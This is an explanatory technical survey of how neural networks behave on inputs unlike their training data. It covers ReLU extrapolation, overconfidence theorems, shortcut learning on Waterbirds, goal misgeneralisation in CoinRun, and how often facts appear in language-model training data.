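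Some methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs recover this evidence from the features before the output layer, but they can't do so if no learned feature responded. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) finds that methods looking only for familiar features consistently miss anomalies of this kind.

### Straight lines beyond the data

A network that estimates a quantity, such as a distance or a price, can output any number instead of one of a fixed list of classes. This makes it easier to see what happens beyond the training data.

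The most studied networks use the ReLU function, max(0, *t*), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU unit is therefore straight except for one bend. Adding and stacking such units gives a function made of straight pieces, or flat pieces if there are several inputs. With one input, a small network of this kind is

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) + 2 · max(0, *x* − 1)

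The network equals *x*² at 0, 1 and 2 and connects these points with straight lines. At 1.5 it gives 2.5 instead of 2.25. Beyond 2 the last line continues with a slope of 3, so the network gives 13 instead of 25 at 5, and 298 instead of 10,000 at 100. Below zero both units are off, so the output is zero, although *x*² rises again.

A ReLU network's output consists of finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear along any straight path away from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves how quickly the slope settles in a simplified case. Along any direction from the origin, the slope approaches a constant, and its deviation from that constant shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, a mathematical limit in which the network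 is infinitely wide and training proceeds in infinitely small steps.

Ordinary networks have finite width and are trained differently, so the researchers also tested networks of various depths and widths. Just outside the training range, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outputs. The networks mostly failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root target functions.

Linear extrapolation is correct when the target function is linear and the training data extends in all directions from the origin. When the researchers held one input constant during training, or included only its negative values, the network made much larger errors outside the training data. They link this to missing combinations of features, as in a photo collection where camels appear only in deserts. The condition is stricter than for a linear model like the one that priced saffron and truffles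 from shopping receipts. A ReLU network can also fit functions that bend, so the training data has to rule out more possible functions.

Networks that use other functions in place of ReLU make different errors. In *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026), a network with S-shaped sigmoid units, trained on *x*² between −3 and 3, leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, is flat on one side and rises on the other. The researchers trained 15 GELU networks, and the outputs of 14 grew without limit in both directions because some units rose to the left and others to the right. One of the researchers' networks gave about 1,100 at *x* = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

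### Why confidence can rise with distance

In a classifier, these straight lines are the scores, and softmax turns growing differences between scores into confidences near 1. The toad photograph, for example, has scores of 3 and 1. If the network has no offsets, multiplying every input number by five also multiplies every score by five. The gap between the scores grows from 2 to 10, and the confidence in "deer" rises from 0.88 to 0.99995, even though the input is now much further from the training data and contains no new evidence of a deer.

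With offsets, the network still becomes highly confident as the input is scaled up, but its confidence may first fall and then rise again for a different answer. Suppose the gap of 2 consists of an offset of 3 and an input-dependent part of −1. At three times the original input, the gap is zero and the confidence is 50%. At ten times, the gap is −7 and the network is 99.9% confident in "general danger".

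*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this happens for almost every starting input. As the input grows, the confidence in some class tends to 1. The growing input eventually enters a linear piece that extends to infinity, and the class whose score rises fastest there ends up ahead of the others by any margin. The proof requires only that no two classes have exactly the same slopes within a piece, and ordinary training would hardly ever produce such a tie. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, doesn't prevent the effect, because a larger input makes up for the division.

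The theorem's more demanding condition is that the inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. It applies better to quantities with no fixed upper limit, such as a bank balance, or a temperature entered in the wrong unit.

Confidence rises this way in this design, but not in all classifiers. The same paper analyses radial basis function networks, which compute scores from the distance between the input and stored reference points. Each point's influence shrinks toward zero with distance, so far from all of them every score approaches zero and the confidence approaches an even split across the classes, which would be 2.5% each for forty signs.

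### Falling back on the average

In experiments on unfamiliar photographs and text, networks often become less confident. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. They tested the networks on data that differed more and more from the training data, such as photographs with added noise, or drawings instead of photographs. The more easily a small classifier could tell the test data from the training data, the closer the networks' outputs generally were to a constant answer.

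The constant was approximately the best output possible without using the input. For a network trained with squared error, this is the average of the training targets. For an ordinary classifier, it is the list of class frequencies. If the forty signs are equally common in training, a network that reverts fully assigns each of them 2.5%. If 88% of the training photographs show one speed-limit sign, it assigns that sign 88% confidence even on a picture of pure noise. Reversion therefore lowers confidence only to the level set by the class frequencies, and the network still outputs a sign.

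The researchers looked for the mechanism in two small image networks. Features from training inputs line up well with the weights of the next layer, but features from unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller values. This shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer until little of the input's effect remains and the offsets mostly determine the output. When the researchers replaced the features in a late layer with zeros, the offsets alone produced nearly the constant answer.

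Some of the networks also estimated their own margin of error. That estimate grew as the inputs became stranger, as the best constant answer requires, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that outputs simply shrink on strange inputs.

Kang and colleagues made this default safe in their experiments by changing what the network predicts. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and trained a network to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that falls back on the average rewards abstains. The trained network abstained more often as the images became noisier, while a standard classifier almost never abstained.

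Reversion is a tendency, and nobody has worked out exactly when it occurs. The paper reports exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered deliberately to mislead the network. The supporting theorem covers ReLU networks with two possible answers, and it shows that features shrink if they fall outside a narrow range of directions. The experiments support the hypothesis that unfamiliar inputs usually fall outside that range. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that some studies found smaller features for unknown inputs while others found larger ones, and that the pattern can differ between classes of the same network.

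### Do the two results conflict?

A network's confidence on an unfamiliar input depends on how that input differs from the training data. Within one linear piece of the network, the gap between two scores is the sum of an input-dependent part and an offset. Scaling the input up makes the input-dependent part so large that the offset stops mattering, and confidence approaches 1. Rotating a picture or adding noise leaves its numbers about as large as before but can weaken their match with the learned weights. The input-dependent part then shrinks, while the offset remains. The same network can behave in both ways, so knowing only that an input is far from the training data isn't enough to predict which will happen.

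| | Rising confidence | Reversion to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Can grow without limit | Mostly images and text of ordinary size |
| Change to the input | Multiplication by a growing factor | Noise, rotation, another style or source |
| Networks | ReLU or similar, with linear output scores | Several image designs and one text design |
| Kind of evidence | Proof, for almost every starting input | Experiments, with a proof for a simplified case |

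Many modern networks also contain layer normalisation, a step that subtracts the average of a layer's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. This largely cancels a fivefold increase in the input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step keeps the average output over random starting weights bounded, however far the input moves. Without the step, there are training sets for which the output grows without limit. The proof again concerns infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. The result depends on the training process, because the paper also shows that some weights fit the data perfectly but give unlimited outputs even with the normalisation.

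A bounded output can still be wrong. In Ziomek and colleagues' small-scale tests, plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones soon levelled off. One target was a straight line, for which continuing the trend is correct. Normalisation prevents a robot arm from receiving an extremely high voltage when the camera image is too bright, but it doesn't make the voltage correct.

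### The exactness criterion

Rocha and colleagues, whose GELU networks fell far short of *x*² at 200, argued in September 2026 that all these failures occur because the network does not compute the process that generated the data. A ReLU network instead continues its last straight piece, and a reverting network returns an average of its training targets. By their criterion, a model generalises to an input outside its training data only if its calculation there is structurally equivalent to the data-generating process. The parts and operations of the two must correspond, so that they agree by construction on every admissible input, rather than just closely on a sample.

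A network can meet the criterion only if its design can express the process exactly and the training data determine which of the expressible functions is the right one. The function |*x*| consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so a ReLU network trained on a short interval around zero can learn it and extrapolate almost perfectly. A sawtooth with fifty teeth also consists of straight lines, but a network trained on three of the teeth has no data about where the other forty-seven bend. No finite ReLU network can express *x*² exactly, so the first condition fails however many training examples there are.

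The opposing view is that better data and larger models are enough. Both contribute to the broken-line approximation of *x*², where adding knots requires more training points and more units.

| Knots | Largest error between 0 and 2 | Output at 5 (true value 25) | Output at 10 (true value 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1, from 0 to 2 | 0.25 | 13 | 28 |
| Every 0.1, from 0 to 2 | 0.0025 | 15.7 | 35.2 |
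| Every 0.01, from 0 to 2 | 0.000025 | 15.97 | 35.92 |
| Every 1, from 0 to 5 | 0.25 | 25 | 70 |

Reducing the error inside the range by a factor of ten thousand improves the output at 5 by only three points, and no number of knots between 0 and 2 would take it past 16. Three additional knots in the right places correct it completely. So data from the new region helps greatly, while more data from the old region and a larger model help very little. An input of 10, however, is still outside the range the data covers. Better data is enough for practical purposes if developers can sample the whole range of conditions that the system will meet, but not if that range is unlimited or unknown in advance.

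However, the criterion is too strong as a statement about when a model gives correct answers. Asked whether 5² is more than 10, the first network in the table computes 13 and correctly answers yes, although its calculation is nothing like squaring. Many classification questions are similar. To recognise a snow-covered stop sign, a model needs only to score "stop" above the alternatives, and there is no known formula for stop signs that it would have to match. Rocha and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, saying that their claim is not about accuracy and that a high score on one new test set doesn't show exactness. But then the criterion describes when a model will be right however far an input is from its training data, and someone who expects larger models to make fewer errors in ordinary use can accept it.

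The two views differ more on long calculations, where each step uses the result of the one before. Suppose each of twenty steps adds an error of up to 0.0001 and doubles any error it receives. The bound on the final error is then about 105. If each step instead halves the error it receives, the final error stays below 0.0002. An exact step adds no error in either case.

The paper cites results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples, as support for this. Li and colleagues trained two kinds of model with the same architecture on the same problems. One kind wrote a program and ran it, and the other predicted the answer directly. The programs did better on precise computation and on combining several concepts, while direct prediction did better on fuzzier perceptual puzzles. These results fit the criterion, but they also show that approximation is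 the better method for some unfamiliar problems.

Exact methods also depend on prior knowledge. In one of Rocha and colleagues' experiments, a search through possible formulas recovered sin(*x*² + *y*²) from 1,200 points. On distant points whose values repeat those in the training range, the formula was correct to within rounding error. The averaged output of six neural networks had an error of 4.43 there, although the true values lie between −1 and 1. The search succeeded because the researchers had included the sine among its building blocks. Without the sine, it returned a wrong formula, which could be recognized as wrong because it fit the training points poorly. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' networks for graphs, such as road maps, handled much larger graphs than those in training once a designer had built the task's non-linear steps into the architecture or the inputs.

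Rocha and colleagues write that the criterion "is not a theorem" and describe what would refute it. One such result is a model that keeps improving, as it grows or gets more data, on a process its design can't express exactly. The improvement would have to appear on inputs outside the training data and continue without fading. The broken line doesn't improve in this way, but it is far simpler than a large network trained on varied data, so it can't settle whether the criterion holds.

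### Large language models

Most of the mathematics above carries over to large language models only indirectly. A language model receives tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so its input can't be scaled up like a number. It receives 5,000 as a short string of digits, not as an input a thousand times larger than 5. Language models also normalise the numbers between their layers. The theorem about rising confidence therefore doesn't directly apply to them, and the theorem about linear extrapolation covers much simpler networks. Ziomek and colleagues extend their bound to a broad class of designs that can include attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens. But the bound holds only in the infinitely wide limit, and it doesn't show whether a sentence is true.

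The forced choice also applies to language models, because softmax divides all the probability among the possible next tokens. But some sequences of tokens spell out "I don't know", so a language model can abstain in words if training has connected those words with unfamiliar questions.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this connection on the language model Llama 2 7B. They measured how well the original model could answer each question and labeled the questions it did badly on "unfamiliar". Then they finetuned the model, which means they continued its training on a smaller set of questions and answers. In one version, the correct answers to the familiar multiple-choice questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers given for the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. As new questions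 became less familiar, the finetuned model's answers approached an even split between B and C.

This resembles the reversion of image networks, but the default answer came from the unfamiliar finetuning examples rather than the training data as a whole, so developers can choose it. When the researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that answer to new questions it was unlikely to get right. The model used the phrase about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions when they put the same number of those labels on random questions instead.

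Training by reward had the same effect. With 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or abstaining, a blind guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining, and the model guessed. When abstaining scored 0, it abstained. These controlled comparisons are good evidence about the cause, but they involve one fairly small model and short questions. They also require testing the original model first to find which questions are unfamiliar to it.

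The exactness criterion gives a different result for a language model that can run programs. A network that predicts the digits of a square directly uses a fitted approximation. If it instead writes a line of code that multiplies a number by itself, and a computer runs it, the result is as exact for five million as for five. The network only has to write the right program. If it writes the wrong one, the results will be systematically wrong in the same way for familiar and unfamiliar numbers, and a programmer can find the mistake by reading the code.

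## Experiments that remove or thin out a feature in the training data

A researcher can test whether a gap in the training data causes errors by creating the gap deliberately. She trains one network on data that contains a feature and another on data in which the feature is rare or missing, keeps everything else the same, and compares their errors. The comparison is much better evidence than an error on an unusual-looking input, because she knows what the training data contained. However, most such experiments use small and rather artificial tasks.

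### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. Only 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land.

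A rule that answers "waterbird" for a water background and "landbird" for a land background classifies about 95% of these images correctly. The background is therefore a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Training that produces a model reliant on a shortcut is called shortcut learning, and it also happens with text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes popular datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Models could often get the answer right from only one of the two sentences.

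Sagawa and colleagues took networks already trained on large general collections and continued their training in three ways. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. Equal sampling draws from each group with the same probability, so each of the 56 waterbirds on land comes up about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Their own method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), repeatedly raises the weight of the groups on which the network is currently doing badly. They also compared the three methods on two existing datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise hair colour, and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like those just described, the rare pairs were those whose second sentence follows from the first but contains a word such as "never".

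| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Equal sampling: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

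The training examples are the same in every column, so whether 56 images were enough for good accuracy depended on the training method. CelebA has 1,387 images of blond men, but its worst-group accuracy under ordinary training was still below 50%. Accuracy on these rare groups was low mainly because they were exceptions to a rule that worked nearly everywhere else. Equal sampling does not always help, and on MultiNLI it slightly lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

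With standard settings, ordinary training on Waterbirds produced a network that classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was 60.0%. The network had fitted the exceptions individually but learned nothing that worked reliably on new ones.

Strong weight decay, which discourages memorisation, lowered worst-group accuracy further under ordinary training, to 21.3%, just as it made Zhou and colleagues' digit-adding networks worse on rare characters. A network that can't fit every example fits the rare ones worst, because they contribute least to the average loss. Under group DRO, the same weight decay raised worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%, because errors on the rare group now counted heavily in the training objective.

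### Changing the size of the gap

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, varied the data and kept the method fixed, the reverse of the comparison above. They generated versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of training images, and one version with plain grey backgrounds. They trained the same kind of network on each version in the ordinary way and tested it on birds against landscape backgrounds and against grey ones.

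| Training images | Worst-group accuracy with landscapes | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The middle column shows that accuracy on the unusual combinations fell from 91.9% to 38.4% as the researchers made them rarer in the training data and then removed them. Because the researchers controlled this change, the result is some of the most direct evidence on this question.

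The network trained with no waterbirds on land still classified 94% of birds correctly on a grey background (last column), so an inability to recognise the birds doesn't explain that fall. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for each class was close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose a duck adds 2 points to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 3. On grey, the total is 2 and the network classifies the duck correctly. In the forest, the total is −1 and the network classifies the duck as a landbird.

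The network in the bottom row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it had no shortcut to learn. Yet its worst-group accuracy with landscapes was 75.2%, about the same as for the network with the 95% shortcut, because nothing in its training data showed that landscapes are irrelevant. Removing a misleading feature from the data therefore works much less well than showing it in every combination.

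### Absent knowledge and unused knowledge

A network may misclassify the duck in the forest because it never learned a feature for ducks, or because it learned one but gives the background more weight. Fixing the first problem requires new training data and usually retraining the whole network, while fixing the second may require only changing the weights in the last layer.

Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two by retraining only the last layer, using held-out data with equal numbers from each group. The last layer can only combine features that the earlier layers already compute, so if retraining it restores accuracy, the features must have been there. In the example above, the new layer might subtract half a point for the forest instead of three, which leaves the duck ahead.

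On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly more than group DRO achieved, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. On MultiNLI the gain was smaller, from 65.9% to 74.7%. (The starting figure for Waterbirds is 11 points above the one that Sagawa and colleagues report for ordinary training, so details of the training matter a good deal even without any change to the data.)

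These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, before they were trained on Waterbirds. The version with a 100% match therefore had a gap in the last training set, but not necessarily in all the data used to train the networks. Another test avoided this complication by starting the networks from random weights. Each picture had one image stacked on top of another. The top image was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom image was something harder to classify, either a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The correct answer depended on the bottom image, but in training the top image matched that answer 95%, 99% or 100% of the time.

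With 100% agreement, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three kinds of picture because the networks relied entirely on the top half. For digits and clothes, a new last layer trained on balanced data still reached high accuracy, so the networks had learned the bottom half's features but weren't using them. For cars and trucks, which are harder to learn, these features were largely unavailable at 100% agreement but became available at 99%, when one picture in a hundred was an exception. Even then, without the new last layer, the networks still relied mainly on the top half.

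The researchers also tried a simpler test, which was to black out the top half and look at the answers. They did not rely on it because a black square has few white pixels and so resembles a 1 more than a 0, which means the network could still be using the shortcut.

When models are trained on real photographs, the problem usually lies partly in the last layer and partly in the earlier ones. When shape and texture conflict, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures restyled to remove the original texture raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. The original network had learned some information about shape that its last layer didn't use, but most of the improvement required changing the earlier layers.

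In their March 2026 study of classes missing from the training data altogether, Chou and colleagues also measured how useful a network's features were by the accuracy of a new last layer. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of weights for many image networks, and the newer set always has the higher accuracy on ImageNet. For one small network, the newer weights score higher than the older ones on ImageNet (79.7% against 77.0%) but lower at identifying types of aircraft (23.0% against 40.4%).

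The researchers used the geometry of the ImageNet features, mainly how many directions each class varied in, to predict which set of weights would do better on nine other datasets. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37%, below the 50% expected by chance.

This result is useful for choosing a network, but 73% overstates how general it is. Eight of the 14 networks compared belong to one family, RegNet, for which the predictions were right 58 times out of 72. For the rest they were right 34 times out of 54, and for the largest network only once in nine. The markers are also of little use for other kinds of unfamiliar input. On corrupted pictures of familiar classes, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. The researchers also did not change what was missing from the data, so the study cannot show that a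 gap caused the poor features.

### A coin that always lay at the end

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions, and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing whether agents can handle levels they have not trained on. A character starts on the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. The agent is rewarded only when the character touches the coin.

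Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels of this game and then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays competent in new conditions but behaves as if it had a different goal.

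In a follow-up test, the researchers tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of each level. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures, and doing it in more levels reduced them further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could lie anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level, including the other four-fifths, where coins never appeared in training and were therefore OOD by the definition used here. The agent needed enough training levels in which the coin and the end of the level were in different places, but it didn't need an example of every coin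 position.

The amount of variety needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, always putting the cheese in the upper right corner. The agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they spread the cheese over a region around the corner during training, performance improved, but the agent still partly relied on location until the region was quite large.

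This kind of failure is hard to detect from a score. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. That was only slightly better than a crude program that just moved and jumped to the right, which got the coin 55.50% of the time because the coin was often in its way. The researchers suggest that the trained agent did better because it avoided obstacles, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

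Armstrong and colleagues also tried a remedy. Their algorithm compared pictures from the training levels with pictures from 50 new levels, for which it received no rewards, and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between them, and after further training the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both goals, without a person's choice, did so in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary and Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, has an interest in it, so independent confirmation would be welcome. Still, the result fits the impossibility theorems, according to which unlabelled inputs alone can't determine the right answers in a new setting, since the person's choice supplied some of the information the data lacked.

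A model can also fail when familiar objects appear in unfamiliar proportions. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth fetching another key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect keys it could not use.

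Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out why a few exceptions may not be enough. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese lies away from the corner in 1% of training levels, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within that margin can therefore produce this agent. If the cheese then lies away from the corner in 90% of levels after deployment, and the agent loses more than 0.5 each time it misses the cheese, its average loss is more than 0.45.

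The theorem shows only that training can go wrong in this way. Langosco and colleagues' result with 2% of levels suggests that it often goes better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied a training method in which a second program keeps selecting the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program selects levels with the cheese away from the corner, so these rare levels become common in training. This resembles group DRO but requires no group labels. They prove that an ideal version of the method avoids the problem. In their mazes, the existing versions were more robust than ordinary training, although some still failed. The method assumes that a simulator can produce the rare levels and that the reward is correct in them, which is easier to arrange in a maze than in traffic.

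### Letter puzzles and chains of thought

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether it works on problems unlike those in training. They trained their own models from scratch on letter puzzles, because nobody can be sure what is missing from a large commercial model's training data.

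The puzzles use two operations. Rotation replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle requires two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Steps and answer both exactly right |
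|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | Same as in training | 100% |
| Three of the four possible pairs | The fourth pair | 0.01% |
| For example, only rotating twice | A familiar operation and a new one | 0% |
| For example, only rotating twice | Only the new operation | 0% |

In the second row, the model had trained on both operations and on every pairing of them except one. When the missing pairing was two rotations, the model rotated APPLE correctly to NCCYR but then tended to shift the letters, as in the most similar pair it had trained on. Shifting gives CCYRN, whereas a second rotation would have given APPLE again. The steps were right 100% of the time, but the answers were right 0.01% of the time.

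The opposite also happened. Rotating and then shifting gives the same result as shifting and then rotating, CCYRN in both cases. Models trained on only one order always gave the right answer and the wrong intermediate string for the other order. Checking only the answers would have missed these errors.

When the researchers continued the training with about 15 examples of the missing kind in every 100,000, the models quickly learned it and the errors disappeared. This leaves little doubt that the gap in the training data had caused them. Zhao and colleagues report similar fragility when they changed the length of the puzzles or the format of the question.

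The near-zero figures make the outputs look worse than they were, because a single wrong letter counts as a complete failure. On the missing pairing, the average edit distance, which is zero for a perfect output, was only 0.13, compared with 0.30 when both operations were new. The paper's evidence comes from these experiments. It also offers a bound similar to that of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, but the bound is uninformative when the test contains only pairs that never occur in training. In that case, its term for the difference between the distributions is twice the largest possible error, so the bound allows anything from perfect performance to complete failure.

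A more serious objection is that small models trained on letter puzzles don't represent large language models. There are only four ways to pair two operations, and a model trained on three of them could treat each as a separate routine. Its training doesn't reward learning the operations as parts it can recombine. A large language model is trained on instructions combined in a vast number of ways, and the CoinRun experiments suggest that this kind of variety can matter more than having an example of every case.

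Zhao and colleagues partly anticipated the concern that these failures are peculiar to tiny networks. They trained models from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, finetuned two existing models with 8 and 14 billion, and report the same overall pattern in all of them, which makes that explanation unlikely. However, 14 billion parameters is modest by 2026 standards, and the researchers did not control the text on which the two existing models had originally trained, so those two tests lack the experiment's main advantage, control over the training data.

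The paper's review of earlier work is also more positive than its title. It cites studies in which writing out steps partly improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, especially long ones, and others in which language models generalised reliably because old and new problems shared an underlying structure. The experiment is good evidence that a model can write fluent steps without having learned a general procedure, but weak evidence for the broader hypothesis that distance from the training data matters and model size does not.

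### From pasted backgrounds to real photographs

In all these experiments, the researchers already knew which feature was the shortcut, because they had put it there or looked for it. Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, and last-layer retraining requires someone to assemble a set of images balanced across the groups. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that even methods that train without group labels almost always use some to choose their settings. Developers won't create these labels for a feature they don't suspect is a shortcut, such as the background.

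Examining the network itself doesn't necessarily show which feature it has learned. Lee and colleagues imagine training data for a translation model in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Suppose the model contains a unit that responds to these male doctors and makes the translation masculine. Nobody can tell from this data whether the unit represents doctors or men, because that would take a sentence about a man who is not a doctor or a doctor who is not a man, and the data contains neither.

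Artificial datasets also make the shortcut look less useful than it usually is. In real photographs, a bird on a lake probably is a waterbird, and a model that ignores the lake loses evidence. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on objects with random backgrounds, it did better on unusual backgrounds and slightly worse on the original photographs when the retraining data included some of them. It gained little on drawings and other renditions of the same objects, where the background was not the main difference.

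*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on realistic medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained models remain susceptible to shortcuts. The clean distinction between knowledge a model lacks and knowledge it has but doesn't use may therefore arise partly because birds are easy to separate from landscapes, whereas a disease is hard to separate from its side effects on an image.

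The researchers chose the sizes of the gaps in these experiments. Sagawa and colleagues matched 95% of the birds to their backgrounds, and Langosco and colleagues moved 2% of the coins. The resulting error rates apply to those percentages. Somebody has to go through a real collection and count to find out how often it lacks a combination and how strongly its shortcuts predict the answer.

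## How often something appears in training data, and how accurate models are on it

Large language models learn mostly from text that people posted on the web for other reasons, so its gaps are unplanned. To check whether models make more errors where the data has gaps, researchers take a test, such as a set of trivia questions, and identify the fact each question requires. They then count the training documents that contain each fact and plot the model's accuracy against that count.

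Counting how often something appears in training data is only possible if the data is open to inspection, which rules out most commercial models. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a match. A search for "Florence" finds pages about hotels and football as well as pages about where Dante was born.

### Trivia questions

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They used software to link names in 2.1 terabytes of text to encyclopedia entries, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The matching was rough. When the researchers read one matched document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained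 enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

Even so, accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this model was over four times as accurate as a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters, so small models can still get well-covered facts wrong.

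The researchers also tried counting appearances of only the name in the question, or only the answer. These counts correlated with accuracy overall, but not for questions whose name and answer appeared together fewer than five times. A model can therefore have trained on a lot of text about a person and still lack a particular fact about them.

Collecting more text from the web may not help much with rare facts, because a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections and found that their counts for the same questions had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. They also fitted a line to BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts at different model sizes. The line reached human accuracy at more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times the size of the largest model they had measured. Extrapolating that far is weak evidence of how larger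 models will perform, especially if their training also changes.

### Are rare facts just harder?

Questions about obscure people might be difficult for reasons other than the training data, such as more convoluted wording. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human answers to Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Humans did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. However, they had the necessary Wikipedia text in front of them, so the check shows only that the rare questions were easy to answer from a page, not that the facts were equally easy to learn.

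The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web collection called C4. They drew 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection), and trained another model on the rest. Both models did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with, but the second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many.

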